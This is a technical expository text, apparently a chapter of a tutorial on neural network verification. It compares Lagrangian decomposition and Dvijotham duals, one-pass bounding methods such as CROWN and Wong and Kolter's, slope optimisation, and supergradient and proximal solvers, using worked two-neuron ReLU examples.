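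This example is unusually favourable because the block for y contains the entire original problem. In a realistic application, each block contains only part of it. The gain also depends on the constraints on the copy. Guignard and Kim require only that the set for y contain X, so y could range over the whole square instead of its four corners. The decomposition would still be valid, but y₁ + y₂ could reach 1.5 and the best bound would fall back to −1.5.

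### Two sources of improvement, and when neither helps

Guignard and Kim distinguish two ways in which the decomposition can improve the bound. One is to reuse the old multipliers. Given any v ≥ 0, set w = Aᵀv. The x parts of L(v) and D(w) are then identical, and the only difference is that L(v) has the constant −vᵀa where D(w) has the minimum of −vᵀAy. If y* is a minimiser,

D(Aᵀv) − L(v) = vᵀ(a − Ay*).

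This gain is never negative, because y* satisfies Ay* ≤ a. In the two-variable problem, v = ½ becomes w = (1, 1) and y* is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the gain is ½ × (3 − 2) = ½ without any further search.

A better choice of w can also tighten the bound. The decomposition has one multiplier per variable, and most values of w do not have the form Aᵀv. Searching over all w may therefore find a tighter bound than any translated v can give, although here (1, 1) is already optimal.

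Sometimes neither source improves the best bound. Guignard and Kim give the example of assigning jobs to agents, where each job needs exactly one agent and each agent has limited capacity. Relaxing the one-agent-per-job constraints leaves a separate capacity problem for each agent. A decomposition would also replace the one-agent-per-job constraints with the convex hull of their zero-one solutions, but the corners of their linear relaxation are already zero-one points, so the best bound stays the same. Guignard and Kim conclude that the extra computation would not be worthwhile inside branch and bound.

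### What carries over to networks

The two network duals are related in the same way as the two methods for assigning jobs. Suppose block Pₖ of the decomposition contained the real ReLUs instead of their triangles. With box limits, each neuron in a layer can vary independently between its own l and u, so the convex hull of the layer is the product of the neurons' triangles. The next linear layer adds a linear equation, which convexification leaves unchanged. Intersecting the hulls of all the blocks therefore gives the triangle relaxation.

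The Dvijotham dual has the same best bound as the decomposition dual, by Salman and colleagues' result, although it looks weaker because it moves the equation z = σ(ẑ) into the objective.

De Palma and colleagues reach the same conclusion through linear-programming duality. The two methods have equal best bounds here, so the decomposition can improve the bound only at multipliers that are not yet optimal. Bunel and colleagues introduce their method by citing the general result that decomposition is at least as strong as relaxation, but that result compares only best bounds, so it does not cover this improvement. The decomposition could improve the best bound only if a block limited its pre-activations jointly, for example to a zonotope (a box stretched and sheared by a linear map).

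A tighter bound before convergence is still useful to a verifier, which may stop thousands of bound computations early. The decomposition also avoids the larger search it can require in Guignard and Kim's setting, because it has half as many multipliers as the Dvijotham dual.

Guignard and Kim prove that, at the best multipliers, suitable averages of the blocks' tied solutions solve the problem over the intersected hulls. The point (ẑ, z) = (1, 1.5), which limits the bound in the two-neuron example to −3, is such an average. They also show that the bound is the true minimum if the blocks have solutions that agree without averaging. In a network, those solutions must also lie on the ReLUs, since points inside the triangles can agree without corresponding to any real input. At ρ = (½, ½), each B copy must be −2 or 2 to lie on its ReLU, while the A copies always add up to 2. No choice of signs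 makes the B copies add up to 2, so the condition fails, as it must because the bound of −3 is below the true minimum of −2.

### Proving the inequality

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper concerns ReLU networks. For every μ and λ,

q(μ) ≥ d(μ, λ).

The proof relies on the fact that if two functions depend on the same variable, the minimum of their sum is at least the sum of their separate minima. This holds because minimising the functions separately allows a different value of the variable for each.

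When ρ = μ, both duals have the same input term, the minimum of −μ₁ᵀW₁z₀ over C, and the same bias term, −Σₖ μₖᵀbₖ. Any difference must come from the hidden neurons, which are independent of each other within each dual.

Take one neuron, with limits l and u and with entries μ and λ. Let c be its entry in Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁, the vector that collects the effect of its output on the next layer. In the decomposition dual the neuron contributes

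minimum over l ≤ ẑ ≤ u of μẑ − cσ(ẑ).

The triangle has dropped out because, as with the sigmoid, the minimum over the hull equals the minimum over the curve. Adding and subtracting λσ(ẑ) changes nothing:

μẑ − cσ(ẑ) = [μẑ − λσ(ẑ)] + [(λ − c)σ(ẑ)].

The elementary fact now gives

min of μẑ − cσ(ẑ) ≥ min of [μẑ − λσ(ẑ)] + min of [(λ − c)σ(ẑ)],

with every minimum over l ≤ ẑ ≤ u. As ẑ moves from l to u, σ(ẑ) takes every value from σ(l) to σ(u). The last term is therefore the minimum of (λ − c)z over the box σ(l) ≤ z ≤ σ(u). The right-hand side is exactly what the neuron contributes to d(μ, λ). Adding up all the neurons proves the theorem.

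Bunel and colleagues' proof takes the same approach but works with the corners of the triangle, so it applies only to ReLUs. The proof above assumes only that the activation is continuous and never decreases. It therefore also covers the sigmoid and tanh, provided that the decomposition uses their exact convex hulls.

The inequality is strict for a neuron when no single ẑ minimises both brackets. In the two-neuron example with c = 1 and μ = λ = ¼ for both neurons, the Dvijotham dual separately minimises ¼ẑ − ¼ReLU(ẑ), which gives −0.5 at ẑ = −2, and −¾z, which gives −1.5 at z = 2. The neuron is fully off in the first term and fully on in the second. Each neuron therefore contributes −2, compared with −1.5 in the decomposition dual, where ẑ = z = 2. With the input term of −0.5, d is −0.5 − 2 − 2 = −4.5, while q is −3.5, as before. Evaluating q instead of d at the same μ thus reduces the gap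 to the relaxation's best bound of −3 from 1.5 to 0.5.

Such a loss can also occur at a neuron that is not ambiguous. Suppose that a neuron is always on, with ẑ between 1 and 3, and that μ = c = 1 and λ = 0. In the decomposition dual, z equals ẑ, so the two terms cancel and the neuron contributes 0. In the Dvijotham dual, the minimum is at ẑ = 1 and z = 3, so the neuron contributes −2. The relaxation represents this neuron exactly, so the whole loss is part of the optimality gap, and better multipliers would remove it.

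The theorem compares the duals only when ρ = μ. When the multipliers differ, q can give a looser bound than d. For instance, q at ρ = (0, 0) is −4, while d at μ = (½, ½) and λ = (1, 1) is −3.

### Eliminating λ

The proof also identifies the best λ. The separate minimisation over z does no harm when its coefficient is zero, which happens when λ = c. In that case the second bracket vanishes, and the first becomes μẑ − cσ(ẑ), the neuron's term in q. For the whole network, the choice is

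λₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁ for k = 1, …, n−1, with μₙ = −1,

and it makes d(μ, λ) equal to q(μ). By Theorem 1 no other λ can do better, and so

q(μ) = maximum over λ of d(μ, λ).

The decomposition dual is therefore the Dvijotham dual after an exact maximisation over half of its multipliers. The formula gives the maximising values directly, without a search. It gives the fixed vector λₙ₋₁ = −Wₙᵀ for the last hidden layer and, for each earlier layer, a product that a solver already computes when it evaluates d.

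Maximising both sides of the formula over μ shows, without using linear programming, that the two duals have the same optimum. Every value of q is also a value of d at some λ, so no choice of ρ gives a bound that the old dual cannot attain. Only one of Guignard and Kim's two sources of improvement is therefore available, namely reusing μ with a better λ.

In the example, holding μ at ¼ for both neurons and changing λ for both gives these bounds:

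| λ | Contribution of each neuron | d(μ, λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| ¼ | −2 | −4.5 |
| ½ | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 1¼ | −2 | −4.5 |

The maximum is q(¼, ¼) = −3.5. Every λ between ½ and 1 achieves it, so the best λ need not be unique. The choice λ = ½ is optimal only because μ = ¼, whereas λ = c = 1 is optimal for every μ.

De Palma and colleagues describe the same relationship geometrically. In a 2021 theorem, they restate the inequality and add that d equals q at the λ given above. They conclude that the decomposition dual searches a subset of the old dual's space that always contains an optimum. In the example, this subset is the plane λ = (1, 1) inside a four-dimensional space. They also note that Salman and colleagues wrote down the same restricted dual in an appendix in 2019 but did not study its effect on iterative solvers.

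The description is correct, but stating the result as a maximum over λ is more informative. Any line through an optimal point is also a subset that contains the optimum, and the bounds elsewhere on that line may be very poor. The set defined by λₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁ has a stronger property, which is that for every μ it contains a λ that gives the best possible bound for that μ. Proving this requires both halves of the 2021 theorem.

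### Using the theorem once, or optimising q

To use this result, a verifier can run its existing solver on d, discard the final λ, and report q at the final μ. This takes one extra evaluation and never makes the final bound worse. Alternatively, the verifier can maximise q from the start. Bunel and colleagues tested both approaches on image classifiers and found that maximising q directly gave the tighter bound in the vast majority of cases.

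Theorem 1 alone does not predict this, since it says nothing about which μ a solver will find. The explanation lies in how the two solvers move. Both use supergradients, which play the role of gradients for concave functions with kinks. A vector s is a supergradient at a point if the linear function that has slope s and matches the dual's value there is nowhere below the dual. The solver adds a small multiple of s to its multipliers. For these duals, one supergradient consists of the constraint violations at the inner minimisers:

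- for μₖ in the Dvijotham dual, ẑₖ − Wₖzₖ₋₁ − bₖ;
- for λₖ in the Dvijotham dual, zₖ − σ(ẑₖ);
- for ρₖ in the decomposition dual, ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ.

Suppose again that μ = λ = ¼ for both neurons. The best μ is ½, so an update should increase both entries of μ. The input term minimizes −½x₁, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ is free. With x₂ = 0, the first linear layer gives 1 for each pre-activation. The Dvijotham dual has ẑ = −2, so its supergradient component for each μ is −2 − 1 = −3, and the solver decreases μ, moving it away from ½. In the decomposition dual, the B copy is 2, so the component is 2 − 1 = +1, and the solver increases ρ.

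This conclusion holds however the tie is broken. For any other x₂, the components of d are −3 − x₂ and −3 + x₂, and those of q are 1 − x₂ and 1 + x₂. Since x₂ is between −1 and 1, the old solver always lowers both entries of μ, while the new one never lowers either entry of ρ.

The step is still reasonable for d, and it also has a component of 2 − 0 = +2 for each λ, which moves λ towards its correct value of 1. If both neurons share the same multipliers and λ is fixed at any value between 0 and 1, the best μ for d is λ/2. At λ = ¼ the best μ is only ⅛, and it reaches ½ only when λ reaches 1. The old solver therefore moves μ towards a value that depends on an inaccurate λ. Replacing λ with 1 at the end improves the bound for the final μ, but it doesn't change the μ that the earlier steps produced.

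The next table shows five steps of both solvers. Each step adds 0.05 times the supergradient to the multipliers and uses x₂ = 0. Each entry applies to both neurons.

| Step | μ | λ | d(μ, λ) | q at the same μ | ρ, optimising q directly | q(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −4.5 | −3.5 | 0.25 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 0.30 | −3.4 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | −3.7 | −3.7 | 0.35 | −3.3 |
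| 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −3.8 | −3.6 | 0.40 | −3.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −3.9 | −3.9 | 0.45 | −3.1 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 0.50 | −3.0 |

Direct optimisation reaches the best bound in five steps. Over the same five steps, the old solver improves d from −4.5 to −3.8, but μ falls and then fluctuates, and transferring the final μ to q gains nothing. Evaluating q at the starting μ, with no optimisation, would have given −3.5. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that q is at least as large as d at the same μ, as it is in every row. It does not guarantee that optimising d moves μ to a better value for q.

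Improving one set of multipliers at a time can even leave the old dual stuck. At μ = ⅛ and λ = ¼, the bound is −3.75, and changing either multiplier alone cannot improve it. Changing λ to 1 leaves the bound at −3.75, but raising μ to ½ then raises the bound to −3. Optimising q amounts to making this change to λ before every step.

This example proves that the inequality is sometimes strict and that a step on d can move μ the wrong way, but we can't infer from it how often either happens in trained networks or how large the effect is. The results also depend heavily on the starting λ. If the old solver had started from λ = 1, the two bounds would have been equal at first and the coefficient of z would have been zero. If it had then chosen z = 2 from the tied values, it would have followed exactly the same path as the new solver. The table also doesn't measure time, and an iteration on q took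 longer in Bunel and colleagues' implementation.

The example is also easier than a deep network because, with a single hidden layer, the correct λ never changes and a solver has to find it only once. In a deeper network the best λₖ is Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁, which changes whenever μₖ₊₁ does. A solver for d then has to correct λ after each change to μ, whereas in q the correction is automatic.

The supergradients show the difference directly. Let λ follow its formula, so that changing μₖ also changes λₖ₋₁. For k ≥ 2, the supergradient component of q for layer k is then d's component for μₖ plus Wₖ times its component for λₖ₋₁:

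(ẑₖ − Wₖzₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Wₖ(zₖ₋₁ − σ(ẑₖ₋₁)) = ẑₖ − Wₖσ(ẑₖ₋₁) − bₖ.

The separate variable zₖ₋₁ cancels. In the old dual, the update to μₖ compares ẑₖ with the output of a linear layer whose input may be inconsistent with the previous layer's pre-activations. In the decomposition dual, that input is always the ReLU's output at ẑₖ₋₁, so the update only has to correct disagreement between the blocks.

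## Getting a first bound from one backward pass

A solver for the decomposition dual can start from any multipliers, but good ones reduce the number of iterations. In the two-neuron example, supergradient ascent took five steps to move both multipliers from ¼ to ½, where the bound is best. A single backward pass through the network produces coefficients that are multipliers for the dual, and in this example it gives ½ directly. The pass takes about as much work as one gradient computation during training.

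### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

For an ambiguous ReLU, the triangle relaxation has one upper side and two lower sides. A one-pass method keeps the upper side and replaces the lower two with a single line through the origin:

αẑ ≤ z ≤ s(ẑ − l), where s = u/(u − l) and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The lower line is valid because αẑ is a weighted average of ẑ and 0, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two, which is ReLU(ẑ).

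Each activation is bounded by one line from below and one from above, so a linear lower bound on the output stays linear as the method carries it back through the network. The method replaces each activation value with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative.

A variant of the running example shows how much the slope α can matter. It has the same inputs and hidden neurons, but one output weight has the opposite sign:

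y′ = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The true minimum is −2, since the first term is at least −2, the second is at least 0, and the input (1, 1) attains both. Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so s = ½. The first neuron has a negative coefficient and gets its upper line, ẑ₁/2 + 1. The second has a positive coefficient and gets its lower line, αẑ₂. Substituting both gives

y′ ≥ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 + α(x₁ − x₂) = (α − ½)x₁ − (α + ½)x₂ − 1,

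and the minimum of the right-hand side over the square is

−1 − |α − ½| − (α + ½).

Any slope from 0 to ½ gives a bound of −2, the true minimum. A slope α above ½ gives −1 − 2α, so a slope of 1 gives −3. With slope 1, the minimum is at (−1, 1), where ẑ₂ = −2. The lower line allows z₂ = −2 there, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

The bound for the original output y = −ReLU(ẑ₁) − ReLU(ẑ₂) does not depend on this choice, because both coefficients are negative and the method uses only upper lines. It returns −3, the best bound the triangle relaxation allows.

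### The recursion and the dual point behind it

In a deeper network, the method repeats the substitution layer by layer. Using the notation of the decomposition dual, start with ρₙ = −1. Then, for k = n−1 down to 1, compute

cₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁,

and for each neuron in layer k, with entry c in cₖ, set

ρ = sc if c > 0, and ρ = αc if c ≤ 0.

For neurons that are always on, s = α = 1, and for those that are always off, s = α = 0. At each stage the output is at least −cₖᵀzₖ plus a constant, so a positive c means a negative coefficient and calls for the upper line. When the sweep reaches the input, the bound is

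min over z₀ in C of −ρ₁ᵀW₁z₀ − Σₖ ρₖᵀbₖ + Σ ρl,

where the middle sum runs over k = 1, …, n and the last over the ambiguous neurons with c > 0. Each term in the last sum is negative. It comes from the constant in the upper line, which is the cost of not knowing whether the neuron is on.

Salman and colleagues describe this procedure as a greedy solution of a relaxed problem, and show that it also has a dual form. De Palma and colleagues write out that form as a Lagrangian for the problem with two lines per neuron. As in the Dvijotham dual, μₖ belongs to the linear layers, but the positive part of λₖ now prices violations of the upper lines, and the negative part prices violations of the lower lines. The inner minimisation then contains each hidden variable only in a linear term, with these coefficients:

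- for a pre-activation ẑ, its entry μ minus sλ if λ > 0, or minus αλ if λ ≤ 0;
- for an activation value z, its entry λ minus the matching entry of Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁.

The recursion sets both coefficients to zero in every layer, with μ = ρ and λ = c. All hidden variables then drop out of the minimisation, and the remaining input term and constants add up to the bound above. The backward pass therefore evaluates a dual at one point, without searching for better multipliers.

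### Wong and Kolter's lower line and CROWN's

One-pass methods for ReLU networks use the same upper line and differ mainly in the slope of the lower one. Wong and Kolter's 2018 method sets α = s, which makes the two lines parallel. Salman and colleagues list Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify as methods with the same restriction, while CROWN and DeepPoly drop it. CROWN, another method from 2018, chooses between the two lower sides of the triangle:

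- α = 1 if u ≥ −l;
- α = 0 if u < −l.

This rule minimises the area between the two lines over the interval from l to u. That area is a constant minus α(u² − l²)/2, so the best slope α is 1 when u > −l and 0 when u < −l.

A smaller area often gives a tighter bound, but not always. When minimising ReLU(ẑ) for ẑ between −3 and 1, CROWN uses slope 0 and returns 0, which is exact. Wong and Kolter's slope of ¼ gives −0.75. In the variant y′, however, their slope of ½ gives the exact answer, −2, while CROWN returns −3. Here u = −l, so every slope gives the same area, and CROWN's tie-breaking rule selects the worst one.

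De Palma and colleagues compared CROWN with Wong and Kolter's method on an adversarially trained convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The two methods took similar time, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average.

Parallel lines can save computation. With α = s, the recursion multiplies c by the same number whatever its sign, so starting from +1 instead of −1 just reverses the sign of every multiplier. One sweep can then give both the lower and the upper bound on a neuron, with only the constants computed separately. CROWN's slope depends on the sign of c, so the two bounds usually need separate sweeps.

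### Starting the decomposition dual from a one-pass bound

Bunel and colleagues proved that Wong and Kolter's multipliers, placed in the decomposition dual, return exactly Wong and Kolter's bound. The input and bias terms are already the same in both formulas, so the proof only has to compare the hidden neurons. An ambiguous neuron contributes

min{ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u}

to q. There are two cases, with ρ = sc in both:

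- If c > 0, the first and third values are both equal to scl, which is negative. The neuron therefore contributes ρl, as in the one-pass formula.
- If c ≤ 0, the first and third values are positive or zero, so the minimum is 0, and the one-pass formula has no term for this neuron either.

Neurons that are always on have ρ = c, and those that are always off have ρ = 0. Neither kind contributes to the total, which is Wong and Kolter's bound. Two intermediate lines of the published proof give the term for the size of the perturbation a plus sign. It should be a minus sign, as in the final formula.

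De Palma and colleagues extended the result to CROWN and other methods with slopes between 0 and 1. The second case still holds because setting ρ = αc makes the three values αcl, 0 and (α − 1)cu, none of which is negative. The Dvijotham dual gives the same bound at μ = ρ and λ = c, because the two duals agree at this λ.

For the variant y′, c = (1, −1) and the one-pass multipliers are ρ = (½, −α). With CROWN's slope of 1, the input term is −2, the first neuron contributes −1 and the second 0, for a total of −3. With Wong and Kolter's slope, the input term is −1 and the total is −2.

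The formula for one neuron also shows that the method is greedy, in that each neuron gets a multiplier that maximises its own contribution, regardless of the effect on earlier layers or the input term. For fixed c > 0, raising ρ lowers ρl and raises (ρ − c)u, so their minimum is highest where they are equal, at ρ = sc. If c < 0, every ρ between c and 0 gives the highest possible value, 0. The slope α then selects one of these tied values, and in the variant y′ an unlucky selection lowers the input term by a full unit.

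A solver that starts from these multipliers begins with a bound at least as tight as the one-pass method's. Individual supergradient steps can lower the dual value, so a verifier should keep the best value, which never falls below the starting bound. Bunel and colleagues started their solvers from Wong and Kolter's multipliers in 2020. De Palma and colleagues switched to CROWN's in 2021 because its bounds are usually tighter.

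### Optimising the slopes

No fixed rule for α is best for every network and property. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables and improves them with a gradient method, now known as α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time. The paper's printed formula takes the minimum of the lower bound over α, but it should take the maximum, because the minimum is the loosest bound.

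In the variant y′, the bound for α above ½ is −1 − 2α, so its slope with respect to α is −2. A gradient step of size 0.1 from CROWN's α = 1 reduces α to 0.8 and improves the bound from −3 to −2.6. After three steps, α is 0.4, the bound is −2, and the gradient is zero.

Deeper networks are harder because the recursion multiplies slopes from different layers. Unlike q, the bound is then generally not concave in the slopes, so a gradient method is not guaranteed to find the best ones. However, the search has fewer variables because it needs slopes only for ambiguous neurons. A slope affects the bound only when the method uses that neuron's lower line.

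#### When the best slopes match the triangle relaxation

Xu and colleagues point out that, with the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes can give the same result as the linear program for the triangle relaxation. They rely on Salman and colleagues' finding that the slopes correspond to dual variables of that program. The two results are guaranteed to be equal if, in addition, no intermediate bound is tighter than the range implied by the relaxed earlier layers.

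The reason is the greedy choice of ρ. Take a neuron with c > 0 whose multiplier ρ is below sc. Raising ρ increases the neuron's own term at rate u. It also changes the best value available from the earlier layers at rate −ẑ, where ẑ is a pre-activation that those layers can produce under the relaxation. If the condition holds, ẑ is at most u, so the total does not fall. If ρ is above sc, the same argument with l shows that lowering ρ does not reduce the total. For c < 0, the same argument lets us move ρ into the range from c to 0, which is exactly the set of values that α can produce. Applying these changes from the last hidden layer back to the first turns any optimal multipliers into one-pass multipliers with suitable slopes.

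Interval propagation and one-pass methods produce intermediate bounds that meet the condition, because they use only constraints that the triangles also imply. Bounds from an exact solver may not. Suppose that a second hidden layer has a single neuron with pre-activation

v = ReLU(ẑ₁) + ReLU(ẑ₂) − 1,

and that the output is −ReLU(v). The true range of v is [−1, 1], but the triangles in the first layer allow v to reach 2. If an exact solver supplies the limits −1 and 1, the upper line for the new neuron is (v + 1)/2, and the one-pass bound is

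−(v + 1)/2 = −(z₁ + z₂)/2 ≥ −1.5.

All the coefficients are negative, so there is no slope to optimise. The linear program gives a tighter bound because its triangle for the new neuron forces v ≤ 1. Its minimum is −1, which is also the true minimum. The decomposition dual also reaches −1, with every multiplier equal to zero, so its multipliers can give a bound that no choice of lower slopes can.

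The same situation arises when branch and bound fixes a ReLU as on or off, which constrains its pre-activation to be at least zero or at most zero. β-CROWN, a later extension, therefore gives these constraints their own multipliers.

#### When joint optimisation goes further

The limits l and u for a hidden neuron can come from one-pass bounds, which depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Xu and colleagues therefore optimise these slopes together with those in the final pass. Better slopes tighten the intermediate bounds, which lowers the upper lines and improves the output bound. A linear program that takes its intermediate bounds as given cannot tighten them this way.

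Suppose y′ is the pre-activation of another hidden neuron, and the network's output is −ReLU(y′). Changing the sign of x₂ changes the sign of y′, so its true range is [−2, 2] and the true minimum of the output is −2. CROWN's slopes give the looser range [−3, 3], and three methods then compare as follows:

| Intermediate bounds on y′ | Method for the output | Upper line for the last neuron | Lower bound |
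|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3], fixed | One pass with the best slopes | (y′ + 3)/2 | −2.5 |
| [−3, 3], fixed | Triangle relaxation, solved fully | (y′ + 3)/2 | −2.5 |
| [−2, 2], from optimised slopes | One pass with the best slopes | (y′ + 2)/2 | −2 |

With fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Joint optimisation improves the bound by the remaining 0.5 by tightening the range of y′.

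This advantage holds only over a linear program with looser intermediate bounds. α-CROWN cannot beat a verifier that also solves the triangle relaxation fully for every intermediate bound. The region between the two lines around each ReLU contains its triangle, so given the same earlier bounds, one backward pass never gives tighter bounds than the linear program. Tighter bounds also give smaller triangles, so the linear program keeps its advantage in later layers. Joint optimisation is therefore still limited by the barrier for single-neuron relaxations that Salman and colleagues measured.

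### Choosing the intermediate bounds

A verifier computes intermediate bounds one layer at a time, treating each pre-activation as the output of a smaller network. When the input region is a box, even interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each pre-activation in the first hidden layer, because these pre-activations are linear functions of the input. From the second layer on, the methods differ in how tight their bounds are and how much computation they need.

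Interval propagation takes the least computation, since a single forward sweep covers the whole network. De Palma and colleagues note that it corresponds to setting all multipliers to zero in either dual. By contrast, a one-pass method starts a new backward sweep from every neuron. Their smallest test network for complete verification has 3,172 hidden neurons. The 1,124 that come after the first hidden layer each need a lower and an upper bound, or 2,248 bounds in total.

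Neither method is always tighter. If the running example's two outputs were pre-activations in a second hidden layer, their lower limits would be as follows:

| Method | Lower limit for y | Lower limit for y′ | Work for the hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −4 | −2 | One forward sweep in total |
| Wong and Kolter | −3 | −2 | One backward sweep per neuron |
| CROWN | −3 | −3 | Up to two backward sweeps per neuron |
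| Better of interval propagation and CROWN | −3 | −2 | The two costs added together |
| α-CROWN | −3 | −2 | CROWN's cost at every gradient step |
| Triangle relaxation, solved fully | −3 | −2 | Two linear programs per neuron |
| True minimum | −2 | −2 | |

Taking the tighter of two methods' limits is safe because both are valid, and it is often worth the extra computation. For y′, interval propagation adds little computation to CROWN and recovers the whole unit lost through CROWN's choice of slope, without any optimisation. Tighter limits in one layer also improve the lines that the method uses to bound the next.

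Bunel and colleagues combined interval propagation with Wong and Kolter's method, keeping the better bounds in each layer. They found that interval propagation alone was significantly worse than Wong and Kolter's method on most of their test images. In their 2021 experiments on incomplete verification, De Palma and colleagues kept this combination but replaced interval propagation with CROWN.

Full optimisation for each neuron takes much more computation. Salman and colleagues note that a practical network may have millions of neurons, and so millions of these subproblems. A dual solver that stops early is faster than a linear-programming solver, but in De Palma and colleagues' tests it still took about a thousand times as long as CROWN to bound the output. Repeating that work for every hidden neuron would take up most of the verifier's running time.

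## Improving the multipliers

A one-pass method sets each neuron's multiplier without considering earlier layers, so its bound usually leaves an optimality gap. An iterative solver reduces this gap by repeatedly evaluating q and adjusting ρ. Bunel and colleagues propose two solvers for the decomposition dual: supergradient ascent, which is simpler, and a proximal method, which does more work per iteration to choose better steps.

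### Supergradient ascent

The solver starts from one-pass multipliers and repeats four steps:

1. Solve every subproblem at the current ρ. The minimisers give the copies ẑᴬₖ and ẑᴮₖ, and the minima add up to q(ρ).
2. Store q(ρ) if it is the best bound so far.
3. Compute the disagreement sₖ = ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ for each hidden layer.
4. Replace ρₖ with ρₖ + αsₖ, where α is the step size.

After the last update, the solver evaluates q once more at the final ρ.

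In the two-neuron example, take ρ = (¼, ¼) and α = ¼. As before, x₂ can have any value, and choosing x₂ = 0 gives A copies of (1, 1) and B copies of (2, 2), so s = (1, 1). The step leads to

ρ = (¼, ¼) + ¼(1, 1) = (½, ½),

and the bound rises from −3.5 to −3, the best that the triangle relaxation allows.

If the solver continues, the bound gets worse. At (½, ½) each neuron has two equally good corners, with ẑ = 2 and ẑ = −2. If the solver uses 2 for both neurons, s is again (1, 1), and the next step gives ρ = (¾, ¾) and a bound of −4.5. If it uses −2 for both, s is (−3, −3), and the bound drops to −5.5. The disagreement doesn't shrink to zero at the best multipliers, so its size is not a reliable stopping test.

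The pseudo-code by Bunel and colleagues returns the value of q at the final multipliers, which may be a looser bound than one from an earlier iteration. Storing the best value so far takes one comparison per iteration. When a program bounds many outputs at once, it should store a separate best value for each.

#### Ties and step sizes

The choice of x₂ also affects the result, so two correct programs can follow different paths from the same starting point. When a coefficient is exactly zero, the published formula for box inputs sets the input to its upper limit, which here gives x₂ = 1. The A copies are then (2, 0), s is (0, 2), and the same step size leads to ρ = (¼, ¾), where the bound is −4.5. A program that computes the input term as −‖W₁ᵀρ₁‖₁ and differentiates it automatically will usually get x₂ = 0, because deep-learning libraries commonly set the derivative of |x| at zero to 0.

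A supergradient step can lower the bound and still be useful, because a small enough step always moves ρ closer to the best multipliers. Let ρ* be optimal. By the definition of a supergradient,

sᵀ(ρ* − ρ) ≥ q(ρ*) − q(ρ).

Expanding the squared distance from ρ + αs to ρ* then shows that the distance shrinks whenever

α < 2(q(ρ*) − q(ρ))/‖s‖².

At (¼, ¼) the bound is 0.5 below its best value. For s = (1, 1) the limit on α is therefore ½, so a step size of ¼ is safe. For s = (0, 2) the limit is ¼, and the step to (¼, ¾) leaves ρ as far from (½, ½) as before. With α = 0.05 and the same rule for ties, the first step changes ρ to (0.25, 0.35) and leaves the bound at −3.5. The second step changes ρ to (0.35, 0.35) and raises the bound to −3.3.

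The limit depends on the unknown optimum, so a solver can't compute it and follows a preset schedule instead. Plain supergradient ascent converges if the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows to infinity. Bunel and colleagues instead use Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2015 for training neural networks. For each multiplier, Adam keeps running averages of s and s², and divides the first by the square root of the second. This makes the step lengths similar for neurons whose disagreements differ greatly in size. In the example, Adam's first step from (¼, ¼) is the same as the plain step because both entries of s are 1. Later steps combine earlier supergradients with the new one, so the argument about distance no longer applies, although the bound remains valid.

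For bounds on image classifiers, Bunel and colleagues reduced Adam's step size linearly from 0.01 to 0.0001. Inside a complete verifier, they started at 0.001, since the initial multipliers came from a closely related problem and needed less adjustment. They also tried constant and 1/t schedules on the Dvijotham dual, but both performed worse.

### Why an iteration resembles training

Evaluating q takes the matrix products of a backward pass because ρₖ₊₁ weights the entries of ẑₖ₊₁. Changing zₖ by δ changes ẑₖ₊₁ by Wₖ₊₁δ, whose weighted sum is ρₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁δ, so the coefficients of zₖ are the entries of Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁. Finding the disagreement between the copies takes the matrix products of a forward pass because it requires the output of each linear layer.

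An ordinary backward pass must process the layers in order, because each layer's gradient depends on the next layer's. In q, by contrast, every ρₖ is known before the iteration begins, so the products for different layers don't depend on each other. The forward products are also independent, since each block uses its own z. In principle, a GPU could therefore compute all layers of many bounding problems at the same time.

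A program can also use automatic differentiation for step 3. If it computes q(ρ) from the closed-form subproblem solutions, the derivative with respect to ρₖ is ẑᴮₖ − Wₖzₖ₋₁ − bₖ, which is the difference between the copies.

### The proximal method

Supergradient ascent uses only one corner of each triangle at a time, so it can overshoot even when the current multipliers are optimal. The proximal method chooses each new ρ by maximising

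q(ρ) − Σₖ (ηₖ/2)‖ρₖ − ρₖᵒˡᵈ‖²,

where ηₖ > 0 controls how strongly the penalty keeps ρₖ close to its old value. Keeping ρ unchanged gives q(ρᵒˡᵈ), so an exact maximiser can't have a lower q. Unlike a supergradient step, an exact proximal step therefore never makes the bound worse.

To find this maximiser, write rₖ = ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ for the disagreement between the current copies. For fixed copies, the best new multiplier is

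ρₖ = ρₖᵒˡᵈ + rₖ/ηₖ.

Substituting this formula leaves a minimisation over the copies, with the objective

L = ẑᴬₙ + Σₖ (ρₖᵒˡᵈ)ᵀrₖ + Σₖ ‖rₖ‖²/(2ηₖ).

L is the augmented Lagrangian, the objective inside q plus a quadratic penalty on disagreement. The solver minimises L approximately, updates ρ with the formula above, and repeats.

The quadratic penalty lets the minimisation balance several corners of a triangle against each other, but it also connects neighbouring blocks. The minimisation therefore no longer separates into small problems with closed-form solutions, and each update of ρ needs an inner loop.

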